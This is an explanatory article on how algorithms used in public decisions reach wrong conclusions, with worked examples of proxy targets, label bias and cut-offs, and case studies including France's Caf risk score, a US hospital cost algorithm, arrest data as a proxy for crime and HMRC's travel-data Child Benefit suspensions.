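# Why algorithms used in public decisions reach wrong conclusions: proxies taken literally, hidden reasoning and badly set parameters

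## How a computed score becomes an official decision

Governments use computer calculations to help decide which benefit claims to check, which tax returns to audit, which defendants to hold before trial and how closely to supervise people on probation. The calculation usually produces a score or a flag that an official acts on, though sometimes the action follows automatically. Such a procedure is called an *algorithm*. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, suggests as a rule of thumb thinking of an algorithm as a computer program. The French family-benefit agency, Caf, computes a risk score every month for each of the 13.8 million households it pays, according to its *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026).

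Such systems reach wrong conclusions about people because the authority's records don't measure what it wants to know, because the records have gaps, or because somebody sets a parameter badly. The person affected often cannot see the calculation, so the mistake goes uncorrected. A complete example, small enough to work out on paper, makes this easier to follow.

### From a public goal to a letter in the post

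Imagine a town benefits office that pays housing support to 10,000 households. Its legal goal is to pay each household the correct amount, but no program can work with that goal directly because nobody knows the correct amounts until someone has reviewed the files. So the office picks a *target*, a recorded outcome for a model to predict. Here, the target is whether a full review of the file found an overpayment of at least €600. This target is a *proxy*, something measurable that stands in for what the office wants to know. It leaves out underpayments and overpayments below €600, and it doesn't distinguish honest mistakes from fraud.

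The model uses three *features*, or pieces of information about a household, each a yes or a no: whether earnings varied from month to month over the past year, whether the benefit exceeds €500 a month, and whether a child over 19 lives in the home. Each feature has a *weight*, the number that sets how much it counts. In this example, the weights are 1.0 for irregular earnings, 0.7 for a large benefit and 0.5 for a grown child, and every household starts from −2.4. A household with irregular earnings and a large benefit but no grown child gets −2.4 + 1.0 + 0.7 = −0.7. To turn that sum *z* into a number between 0 and 1, the program computes 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), which for −0.7 comes to 0.332, or 33.2%.

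Three yes-or-no features give eight kinds of household. The last column shows what reviewers would find if they checked all 10,000 files, which a real office would never have the staff to do.

| Irregular earnings | Benefit over €500 | Child over 19 | Sum | Score | Households | Overpaid by €600 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | −2.4 | 8.3% | 4,000 | 333 |
| no | no | yes | −1.9 | 13.0% | 500 | 65 |
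| no | yes | no | −1.7 | 15.4% | 2,000 | 309 |
| yes | no | no | −1.4 | 19.8% | 1,500 | 297 |
| no | yes | yes | −1.2 | 23.1% | 300 | 69 |
| yes | no | yes | −0.9 | 28.9% | 200 | 58 |
| yes | yes | no | −0.7 | 33.2% | 1,200 | 398 |
| yes | yes | yes | −0.2 | 45.0% | 300 | 135 |

The office now needs a *cut-off*, the score at which it treats a case differently. If it chooses 30%, the 1,500 households in the bottom two rows get a letter asking for a year of payslips. At 25%, another 200 households would get one. A caseworker opens the file and may suspend payment until the payslips arrive, which for the family is the decision. The weights, the starting value, the cut-off and the one-year look-back are all *parameters*, numbers that determine how the system behaves, and somebody or some procedure had to set each of them.

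The real French score follows the same steps. Caf predicts overpayments of €600 or more that have run for at least six months, using 17 features in one version of the model and 11 in another. There is no automatic cut-off. Inspectors choose households from a list sorted from highest score to lowest, and they also weigh other information, including the driving route for home visits. An earlier version had 33 features. Journalists obtained its code, and Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine* describes the same two steps of adding up weights and converting the sum to a number between 0 and 1. It reports that 89% of the people flagged by that version had scores of 0.6 or more.

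### The fitting rule, and why its results are literal

The weights in the example came out of thin air. A real office would get them from past cases, a few thousand files for which it already has both the features and the result of a review. The rule for choosing them fits on one line:

$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_{w}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(y_i,\, f_w(x_i)\big)$$

Here *n* is the number of past cases and *x<sub>i</sub>* are the features of household *i*. The outcome *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if reviewers found the overpayment and 0 if they did not, *f<sub>w</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>)* is the score that the weights *w* give that household, and *L* is a penalty for the gap between score and outcome. The computer looks for the weights that minimise the average penalty on past cases, adjusting them until the average stops falling. For logistic regression, the type of model in the example and in France,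 the usual penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the score gave to the actual outcome. If a household with a score of 33.2% turns out to be overpaid, the penalty is −ln 0.332 = 1.10; if it does not, the penalty is −ln 0.668 = 0.40.

Caf fitted its weights to 12,000 files that its staff had picked at random and checked. It publishes these weights as odds ratios. An odds ratio is the factor by which a feature multiplies the odds of an overpayment. (A weight of 0.7 corresponds to an odds ratio of e<sup>0.7</sup>, about 2.) In the newer of its two models, having a child over 19 at home multiplies the odds by 2.1.

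The formula has no term for whether a family can get through a month without the money, whether the office itself caused the overpayment, or whether the same people get checked year after year. Two sets of weights could differ enormously in these respects, and the rule would still rank them equal if their average penalty were the same. The result is a *literal reading* of the task, meaning that it follows exactly what somebody specified or recorded, even when a person with common sense would notice that they meant something else.

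The French model predicts whether a household has been overpaid by €600 or more. Other things equal, the odds are 2.9 times as high for a household that receives more than €1,400 a month in benefits as for one that receives less than €200. Caf explains that this is partly because such files tend to be complicated, with several benefits that affect one another. But it is also because a household that receives more can more easily be overpaid by €600. The choice of target therefore leads to more checks on people with large benefits, without anyone having to decide that they deserve them.

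The *Harvard Business Review* article *Algorithms Need Managers, Too* (Luca, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) names two ways in which algorithms differ from people. Algorithms are literal, and they are "black boxes", which may predict an event well without showing what will cause it or why. It is useful to consider these differences together, because a literal mistake would probably not last long if everybody could see it.

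Luca and colleagues' best example of an algorithm's literalness comes from a West Coast city that wanted to choose restaurants for health inspections. The model found violations with far fewer inspections than the old method, and the officials liked it. When the researchers asked for concerns, there was an awkward silence before one official pointed out that crowded neighbourhoods tended to have more violations, and also more poor and minority residents. She did not want the model to single them out. The researchers call this a soft goal, one that people hold without stating it, and they added it to the model as a limit on the number of inspections in each area.

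The housing model above is a black box to the family that gets the letter, but not to the office, which can do the sum by hand. Opacity can come from secrecy as well as complicated mathematics, among other sources. Caf's national body refused for years to release the code of the model in use. It published the current code on 15 January 2026. La Quadrature du Net (2026), a digital-rights group, welcomed the release but is still challenging the score as discriminatory before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

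### Rules, record matching and language models

A model with fitted weights is a *learned* model, but much official computing doesn't use one. The oldest alternative is for people to write the rules themselves, as they did for the "expert systems" of the 1970s and 1980s. Zuiderveen Borgesius reports two standard complaints about these systems: writing down specialists' knowledge took a great deal of time and money, and rules that are simply true or false handle matters of degree badly. Simple points scores are still used, however. Dutch probation officers use one called STATIC-99R for men accused or convicted of sexual offences. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security, 2026) describes how the officer answers ten questions, adds up whole-number points and reads off one of four risk bands. The tool's developers looked for the factors most closely associated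 with reoffending and gave each a fixed number of points.

*Data matching* uses fixed rules, not predictions, to compare two sets of records and pick out people whose entries conflict. For instance, the employment office may have wages for March while the benefit file has none. Of the 31.5 million checks that Caf carried out in 2024, 92% were of this kind, automatic corrections after data exchanges with other bodies. Caf used the risk score to select 166,000 checks, under 1% of the total, but these included nearly half of the home visits, which are the checks people mind most.

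*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates reviews of US food benefit cases using a learned risk model and a language model, the newer technology behind chatbots. The risk model ranks cases by the chance of a payment error above $56, but it doesn't show the reviewer where to look, and a high-ranking case may contain no error. The language model would read the documents in each file and flag specific discrepancies, such as a wage that a caseworker copied incorrectly from a payslip. It would miss income from a job the applicant never mentioned, because nothing in the file shows it. In the simulation, reviews guided by risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as reviews guided by both tools. This result assumes that the language model catches 80% of the errors visible in a file and that 80% of its flags are genuine, which no agency has yet confirmed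 in practice.

Learned models, hand-written scores, data matching and language models all appear in documented cases of wrong official decisions, and one agency may well use several of them together.

### Counting the errors

In the invented town, 1,664 of the 10,000 households were overpaid by €600 or more. That share, 16.6%, is the *base rate*. With the cut-off at 30%, the office writes to 1,500 households, of which 533 were overpaid by that much. The other 967 are *false positives*, households flagged wrongly. Another 1,131 overpaid households scored below 30% and got no letter. These are the *false negatives*. Almost two in three letters therefore go to the wrong households, and the office misses about two thirds of the overpaid ones. Still, 1,500 letters sent at random would have found only about 250 cases, less than half as many. Both descriptions are fair, but people who argue about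 these systems tend to quote only one.

These proportions are plausible. Lighthouse Reports learned from the agency's figures that 35% of the French households the earlier model flagged from 2019 on had to repay something, compared with roughly 15% in random checks a few years before. In 17% of the investigations, the agency turned out to owe the household money. Elsewhere, false negatives can be the larger worry. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that a widely used hospital tool for spotting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed 67% of the patients who had it while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital patients.

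Two further measures apply to the scores themselves, before anyone picks a cut-off. *Calibration* is agreement between predicted and actual frequency. The 1,200 households in the seventh row have a score of 33.2%, and 398 of them (33.2%) were overpaid, so the score is well calibrated there, as the example was designed to show. If reviewers had found only 200, the score would have been about twice the actual rate. OxRec, a probation tool from Oxford, similarly overestimated reoffending so much on Dutch data that its predictions had to be reduced by a constant factor before probation services adopted it.

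The other measure is the *AUC*, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a random person with the outcome has a higher score than a random person without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For example, if two overpaid households have scores of 45% and 20%, and two that were not overpaid have 33% and 8%, the overpaid household has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. For the whole town, counting ties as half, it is 0.68. The AUC depends only on how the scores are ranked, so halving every score in the table would leave it at 0.68 but ruin the calibration.

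### Four senses of "wrong"

All these measures compare a score with the recorded target, and that limits what they can catch.

Some conclusions are wrong because the facts behind them are false, even if the arithmetic is correct. For example, a file may list a 20-year-old as living at home after they moved out in the spring, or a matching program may have combined the records of two people with the same name. Other conclusions are wrong because the scores predict their target poorly. The scores may be too high, or they may rank people hardly better than chance. Calibration detects the first of these problems and AUC the second, provided the outcomes in the test data are sound.

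A model that accurately predicts the wrong target still passes every such test. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, use the example of child-welfare hotlines, where staff decide which calls to investigate. Staff need to know what would happen to a child if they did nothing, but their records show what happened after earlier staff had stepped in for some children and not for others. Children who were helped successfully look low-risk in the data, so a model that predicts the records accurately may advise against stepping in for the very children who would benefit. Zhang and Coston had 11 language models write prediction programs for settings like this one. When the request contained no hint, none of the six older models dealt with the problem in the child-welfare setting, and the five newer ones did so in 23% of their answers. In 57% of the newer models' answers,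 the explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not solve it. When the request gave full instructions about the target and the method, nearly all the programs were correct.

Finally, an office can misuse an accurate prediction. A score is a forecast, and Luca and colleagues warn against treating it as advice. Short tweets may be shared more often, for example, but that is no reason to expect that shortening a tweet will get it shared more. An accurate forecast also doesn't guarantee that anyone benefits. Liu and colleagues, who insist on distinguishing between prediction, decision and outcome, cite an observational study suggesting that Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts had little or no effect on students. At Georgia State University, however, an advising programme that drew on student data raised graduation rates by seven percentage points in a six-year randomised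 trial.

In the invented town, a score of 33% is a decent reason to look at a file, or to ring the family and offer help with the forms. If the office instead suspends payment at that score, it cuts off two households that have no large overpayment for every one that does, even though the prediction is exactly right.

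## Predicting a substitute for what the authority wants to know

If the office in the invented town had wanted to find fraud, its scores could have been exactly right about overpayments and still badly wrong about fraud. Researchers call this problem *label bias*, a systematic difference between the outcome recorded in each past case (the label) and what the authority wants to know.

### How the gap gets into the score

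Write *Y*<sup>∗</sup> for what the authority wants to know about a person and *Y* for what its records contain. Given enough past cases and a flexible enough model, the fitting rule brings the score for someone with features *x* close to the average recorded outcome among people with those features. That average has two parts:

$$f(x) \approx \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x] = \mathbb{E}[Y^* \mid x] + \mathbb{E}[Y - Y^* \mid x]$$

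The symbol E[… | *x*] means the average among people whose features are *x*. The first part is what the authority wants to know. The second is the average gap between record and reality for people with those features. More data doesn't shrink this gap, and tests on new records don't reveal it.

A gap between the substitute and what the authority wants to know may do little harm if it is the same for everyone. If every patient's medical bill is $2,000 below the cost of the care they need, the order of the patients doesn't change, and a programme with 100 places still admits the same 100 people. Problems arise when the gap differs between groups, because that can change who is admitted.

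In a hypothetical hospital, two groups of patients are equally ill. Patients in group A cost $10,000 a year, while those in group B cost $7,000 because they get less care for the same illnesses. The hospital offers a dedicated nurse to anyone whose predicted cost is above $9,000. If a model's inputs include something that separates the groups, such as last year's spending, it correctly predicts $10,000 for group A and $7,000 for group B, so only group A gets nurses.

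Deleting group membership from the features helps only if the other features don't reveal it. If they suggest that a patient belongs to group A with probability *q*, the predicted cost is $7,000 plus *q* times $3,000, which exceeds the cut-off when *q* is above two thirds.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, derive a general formula for this. They measure bias by altering the signs of gender in an application and seeing how far the score moves. If the error in the labels depends only on gender, the bias of a model fitted to those labels is

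$$\text{bias with true labels} + (\text{men's average label error} - \text{women's average label error}) \times s$$

where *s* is how much the alteration changes the probability, judging by the features, that the applicant is a man. They tried it on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. They treated the admissions officers' scores, from 4 to 20 points, as the truth, then added points to the men's scores and took the same number, on average, from the women's. The model never saw gender as a feature. It worked from long lists of numbers that a language model had computed from the CVs, essays, letters and transcripts. Even so, *s* came to 0.91, so about nine tenths of the artificial advantage passed into the predictions.

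The first term wasn't zero either. The model fitted to the unaltered scores marked male versions of an application 0.64 points lower, with a wide margin of error. Isley and colleagues suggest that the model used gender as a substitute for some qualifications that are associated with it but were missing from the lists of numbers. A biased result therefore doesn't prove that the labels were biased. They propose having a language model score each application on hundreds of criteria written by experts, and predicting from those scores alone. In their data, this reduced the disparities and improved the quality of the admitted class.

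*Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) found that wrong labels contributed more to unfair models than having too few members of a disadvantaged group in the data, which people often blame. This was particularly true when other features revealed who belonged to the group. The study altered seven datasets to compare the two problems. It removed some or all members of the disadvantaged group from the training data and, separately, changed a fraction of the group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. For example, if half of a group repay their loans and 30% of those labels are flipped, the records show that only 35% repaid.

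### Medical cost in place of illness

Researchers can rarely see all of a commercial model's inputs, its target and what later happened to the people it scored. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had all three for a product that American hospitals and insurers use to choose patients for "high-risk care management". These programmes give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year in the United States.

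The data came from a large teaching hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary-care patients between 2013 and 2015. The model predicted each patient's total medical cost for a year from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and detailed costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for enrolment and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who could consider enrolling them.

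The researchers checked the scores against measures of illness that did not come from the bills. They counted each patient's active chronic conditions and looked at readings such as blood pressure, cholesterol and HbA1c, a blood test that shows how severe diabetes is. At the 97th percentile of the scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had worse readings for diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia.

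The score predicted cost well for both Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and the figures in the top 5% were similarly close. But among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, so the score understated how ill they were. They had fewer planned operations and specialist visits and more emergency visits and dialysis. The researchers list several likely reasons, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors.

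The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers compared a White patient just above the 97th-percentile cut-off with a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill, which raised the Black share of the group above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase measures the size of the disparity, but no hospital could have achieved it with a better model, because the swaps used the patients' actual health in the year being predicted.

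A second experiment better indicates what a hospital could do. The researchers fitted three new models that differed only in what they predicted, using two thirds of the data, and tested them on the rest. Each row of the table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
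| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The new model was worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding ill ones. Doctors' discretion made much less difference. Of the patients who actually enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with the same scores.

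### What happened after the study

The researchers took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The two teams then kept the features and the fitting procedure but replaced the target with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The teams planned to build the change into a later version of the product.

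The study did not name the product. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified it as Impact Pro, from UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum, and reported that New York's insurance and health regulators had told the company to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or stop using it. UnitedHealth replied that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". That was true, and it is a clear example of taking a proxy literally.

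In May 2024, the US health department then published a rule with a section on "patient care decision support tools" (Federal Register, 2024). Health-care organisations under the rule must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from their use (CustomsMobile, 2024, a site that reproduces US regulations). A court has since struck out the rule's provisions on gender identity (IFEBP, *HHS Vacates Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health Programs*, 2026). The duty to look for risky tools depends on their inputs, but the fault in Impact Pro was in its target. The duty would cover Impact Pro because it used age and sex. A model that predicted cost from diagnoses and past bills alone could have the same fault and fall outside the duty.

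Spending remains a common target of prediction. Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, pays private insurers according to a formula that predicts each member's spending from demographics and diagnoses. More than $450 billion a year goes through these private plans, according to Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms*. Spending is easier to defend as a target here because the formula is meant to cover insurers' bills. But if a group has received too little care in the past, payments based on past spending will be too low to cover the care its members need. A study reported by Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) found that adjusting the formula could reduce racial and ethnic disparities without disrupting the overall system.

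### Arrest in place of crime

Hospitals can compare bills with blood tests, but courts have no similar check on their records. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial wants to know whether that person will commit a crime, but the records mostly contain arrests and convictions. Many crimes never lead to an arrest, and people may be arrested for things they didn't do. The choice of what to predict affects many people. Liu and colleagues cite a 2019 estimate that over 60% of Americans live in places that use risk assessment tools before trial.

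There is ample evidence that members of racial minorities run a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, which the police find largely by looking for them. Many researchers therefore test risk scores only on arrests for violent crime, where the police have less discretion. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) examined whether that solves the problem. They calculated how often an arrest followed in about 3.5 million violent incidents known to the police in 16 US states from 2007 to 2016, each with one victim and one offender.

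Within states, Black and White offenders were arrested at similar rates for murder and rape, but White offenders were arrested at higher rates for robbery and assault. This was mainly because police forces in areas with a larger share of Black offenders made arrests in fewer cases. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into less serious violence against Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. When they adjusted for the details of each crime, the direction of the racial difference depended on which crimes they included.

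So arrest records can err in opposite directions for different crimes, and a single correction for race would not fix them. Arrest rates also varied widely by place and type of offence. A model fitted to re-arrests may seriously underestimate the risk from people whose crimes seldom lead to arrest. Fogliato and colleagues give sex offenders as an example. Their data can't show how large the errors are overall, because it excludes unreported crimes.

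### When an extra feature makes things worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that adding features to a model can worsen its predictions when the target is a proxy. The usual advice is to include as many features as possible, on the grounds that useless ones do no harm. More features generally do help if the record differs from the truth only by independent noise, such as a clerk's occasional random typing errors. But suppose that, among people who are alike in all other features, a higher value of one feature goes with more of the recorded outcome and less of the true one. Under fairly mild mathematical conditions, leaving that feature out improves predictions of the true outcome.

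A small calculation shows how this can happen with neighbourhoods. Suppose residents of two districts commit two offences a year on average, with the same variation from person to person. In the first district half of all offences lead to an arrest, and in the second only one in ten. Now take one person from each district who was arrested once last year. An arrest is a rare event in the second district, so it suggests that the person offended more often. With a standard assumption about how much people vary (a gamma distribution with shape 2), the estimates for next year are:

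| | Expected offences | Expected arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Person in the heavily policed district | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Person in the lightly policed district | 2.7 | 0.27 |

A model that uses the district to predict arrests will rate the first person almost four times as risky as the second, although the first is likely to commit fewer offences. Without the district, it would give them the same score, which is still wrong but a smaller error.

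The result depends on the assumption that the two districts have equal crime, so Zanger-Tishler and colleagues varied it. They took 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county and fitted one model on age and past arrests, and another that also included whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Nobody knows who actually offended again, so they simulated reoffending under a range of assumptions about how location relates to crime. The model without location did better if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others of the same age and record, and worse if they were sufficiently more likely to. This *sensitivity analysis* can't show which assumption is true, but a court can use it to see what it would have to believe before adding location to the model.

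They also returned to the hospital case, using an artificial dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. Two models predicted cost, one from 150 features and the other from 128 that described only current health, without past spending or demographic details. At every programme size, the smaller model found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it enrolled more Black patients. An agency that has no better target than cost can therefore still reduce the problem by changing which features the model uses.

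### An inaccurate claim in place of fraud

Fraud requires intent, which a benefit file seldom shows. According to *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026), one of the British welfare department's models instead predicted whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, which covers both deliberate fraud and honest mistakes. Journalists later reported that the system made more errors for some groups than others, including by age and disability.

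Suppose 2% of claimants commit fraud, whether their files are simple or complicated. Another 3% of people with simple files make an honest mistake, compared with another 18% of people with complicated files. A perfectly calibrated model that predicts whether a claim is inaccurate gives the first group a score of 5% and the second a score of 20%. If the department sends investigators where scores are high, it will investigate people with complicated files far more often, although they are no more likely to commit fraud.

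Whether that matters depends on what the department does with the flag. If someone rings the claimant and corrects the payment, inaccuracy is a good target, because honest mistakes need correcting too. It is a poor target if the flag starts a fraud investigation, because even among people with complicated files whose claims are inaccurate, nine in ten have done nothing dishonest. Caf's target also takes no account of intent. Such a proxy is tolerable as long as the agency's staff remember that it measures inaccuracy, which is hard once a screen shows the number under the heading "fraud risk".

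### If every target is a proxy

A strong objection to this criticism is that no agency can measure illness, dangerousness or dishonesty directly, so every target is a proxy and it is too easy to find fault with any particular one. Ceccon and colleagues accept that bias in measurement is inevitable. Obermeyer himself told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that cost is an efficient summary of a person's health needs, available in many datasets and usable without any cleaning. His preferred alternative, a count of chronic conditions, is also flawed because it includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed, so people who see doctors less will probably look healthier than they are.

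No target is perfect, but some are better than others, as the three targets in the hospital experiment showed. An agency that compares several targets before choosing one will at least learn how much the choice matters. The comparison needn't require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method that could identify the least biased of the same three targets using 1,024 patient records, 3% of those available.

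Another approach is to correct the flawed record with measurements that don't share its flaw. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) tries this on emergency-department spending, using blood pressure, cholesterol, HbA1c and a depression score as the independent measurements. The bias was artificial, so that the researchers could know the right answer. In real use, users would have to be confident that these measurements were sound for every group.

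Psychologists have dealt with this problem for decades, because nobody can observe depression or intelligence directly either. They use the term *construct validity* for how well a measure captures what it is meant to capture. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check, because it is a reliable and well-measured indicator of how much care people use. That seems right if the check looks only at care use. But cost failed when Obermeyer and colleagues compared the score with independent signs of illness in each group, which is also a fairly conventional check.

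### Testing whether a model predicts the wrong thing

Part of construct validity is *discriminant validity*, which requires that a measure does not capture something else instead. A depression questionnaire that works equally well as an anxiety questionnaire lacks it. Coston turns this idea into a statistical test for models that predict yes-or-no outcomes. The evaluator doesn't need to observe the true target, only one or more acceptable proxies for it and one "impermissible" outcome that the model should not be predicting. The test then has five steps:

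1. Choose the outcomes. For law-school admissions, the acceptable ones might be first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam, and the impermissible one might be race.
2. Recalibrate the model's score separately for each outcome, using cases set aside for the purpose. This converts one score into a probability of good grades, a probability of passing the bar, and a probability of being white.
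3. For each person, calculate the penalty for each of these probabilities, for example with the logarithmic penalty used to fit the housing model.
4. Rank the penalties within each person, with 1 for the outcome that the score predicted best. If the score did not favour any of the four outcomes, the impermissible one would have an average rank of 2.5.
5. Shuffle the penalties within each person many times and count how often chance alone gives the impermissible outcome an average rank as high as the real one. If this happens in fewer than 5% of shuffles, the model passes. An evaluator who tests several models or several impermissible outcomes has to apply a stricter threshold.

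When there is only one acceptable proxy, the test uses the difference between the two penalties instead of ranks. Passing is evidence that the model predicts the acceptable outcomes better, but failing is inconclusive because the model may be at fault or the sample may be too small.

Coston applied the test to a model that predicts first-year law-school grades from an admission test and college grades. The model passed for gender, which was the worst-predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7% of people and the best-predicted for 2.4%. It failed for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of people. A second model, trained to hide race, also failed because its score still contained information about race. Without the recalibration in step 2, it would have appeared to pass.

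The 91% needs some caution, however, because 93% of the people in this dataset are white. After recalibration, a score made of random numbers would give everyone a 93% chance of being white, with an average penalty of about 0.25. The same score would give everyone a 50% chance of having first-year grades above the median, with a penalty of 0.69. Random numbers would therefore also seem to predict race better than grades. Coston recalibrates partly to remove the effect of base rates, but by this arithmetic a good part of it remains. The AUC is stronger evidence because it does not depend on base rates, and it supports her conclusion. It is 0.89 for race, 0.76 for passing the bar, 0.63 for first-year grades and 0.50 for gender.

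The results were less clear for COMPAS, a commercial risk score for criminal defendants. Coston tested whether it predicts re-arrest within two years better than it predicts being under 25, or being Black. COMPAS failed the test for age and narrowly failed it for race, with a *p*-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. The AUCs were almost the same, at 0.70 for re-arrest, 0.69 for age and 0.68 for race. The caution about base rates also applies to the age result, because far fewer of these defendants were under 25 than were re-arrested.

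Even if the model had passed, the test would not have shown whether re-arrest is a good stand-in for crime, because it takes the acceptable proxies as given. Coston advises developers whose model keeps failing on a large sample to reconsider their choice of target, and warns against adjusting the model until it passes.

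## Treating gaps and averages in records as facts

Data matching and fixed rules involve no machine learning, and they are the simplest examples of taking records literally. A program finds a flight out of the country but no flight back, or a year's wages but not the weeks in which the person earned them, and a rule written in advance determines what that means. The mistake is usually in the rule, and anyone who read the rule could find it. Even so, governments in Britain, Australia and Michigan acted on such rules against tens or hundreds of thousands of people.

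### A flight out and no flight back

The United Kingdom pays Child Benefit to around 6.9 million families, at £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each further one. Families who move abroad usually lose the right to it, but they have to report the move themselves. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority that pays the benefit, may not hear from a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday. HMRC therefore asked the Home Office, the interior ministry, to compare a list of claimants with airline passenger data and return the names of those who seemed to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, gives the fullest account of what followed in *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

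The passenger data comes mainly from details airlines send before departure, so it includes people who missed the flight or cancelled the trip. The government doesn't collect border-control data on people leaving, and its data on people arriving wasn't available on the systems the Home Office uses to share data. A match that seemed to show a parent had left and not returned therefore showed only that an airline had listed the parent on a flight out and that the Home Office had found no later flight in. Parents who came home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel looked the same in the data as parents who had emigrated.

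*'Deeply troubling'*, by The Detail, the Belfast news site that first exposed the problem, describes several of the people affected. One woman lost her benefit over a trip to Norway, although she never went because the wedding she was due to attend was cancelled. Another had missed her flight because she was in intensive care with sepsis. A single mother in Yorkshire was told that she had moved to Spain, though she had never been there and had no passport.

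HMRC knew the data was imperfect, and its 2024 pilot allowed for this. It sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants. Before contacting anyone whose name the Home Office returned, experienced staff checked the payroll tax system, Pay As You Earn (PAYE), for signs that the person still had a job in the UK. If they found any, they dropped the case without contacting the family. In the remaining cases, HMRC suspended payment at once and asked for proof of residence.

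Three things changed before the first full rollout in August 2025. HMRC moved the payroll check to the end of the process, after payment had stopped, because staff with compliance experience were not available in time and it thought the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. For travel to most European countries, it also sent claimants a 14-page letter with over 70 questions. The Home Office accidentally searched five years of travel instead of the last 12 months, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun, because the share of claimants matched was about the same as before.

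The longer look-back made the missing flight weaker evidence. After four years, other records should show whether a parent really left and whether they came back. Some matches involved children born after their parent had supposedly emigrated, which checking the date of birth would have caught.

By October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. It told the auditors that this involved no automated decision-making, because a member of staff stopped each payment. HMRC had internally assessed the risk of wrongly flagging families as "remote" and "tolerable", according to The Detail's *HMRC deemed risk ‘remote’ before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands*. The pilot had already shown that 46% of the people matched were still eligible or still had a job in the UK.

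The rule failed worst in Northern Ireland, where many people fly out of Belfast and come home through Dublin, crossing a land border where nobody records them. HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), told Parliament's Treasury Committee that HMRC had opened enquiries into 826 claimants in Northern Ireland and that 744 of them, or 90%, turned out to be eligible. Dunton (2026) reports in *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* that another senior official told the committee the pilot had probably covered only 140 cases there, which may have been too few to reveal the problem. That explanation is not convincing. If nine in ten of those 140 people were also eligible, that would be 126 eligible people, compared with about 64 at the pilot's overall rate. Sorting the results by region would have shown the difference.

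### Counting the eligible families

Reports of the case give very different numbers of wrongly suspended families, mostly because they count different things at different dates. The audit office's figures, as of April 2026, allow a comparison between the pilot and the rollout:

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
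| Found eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

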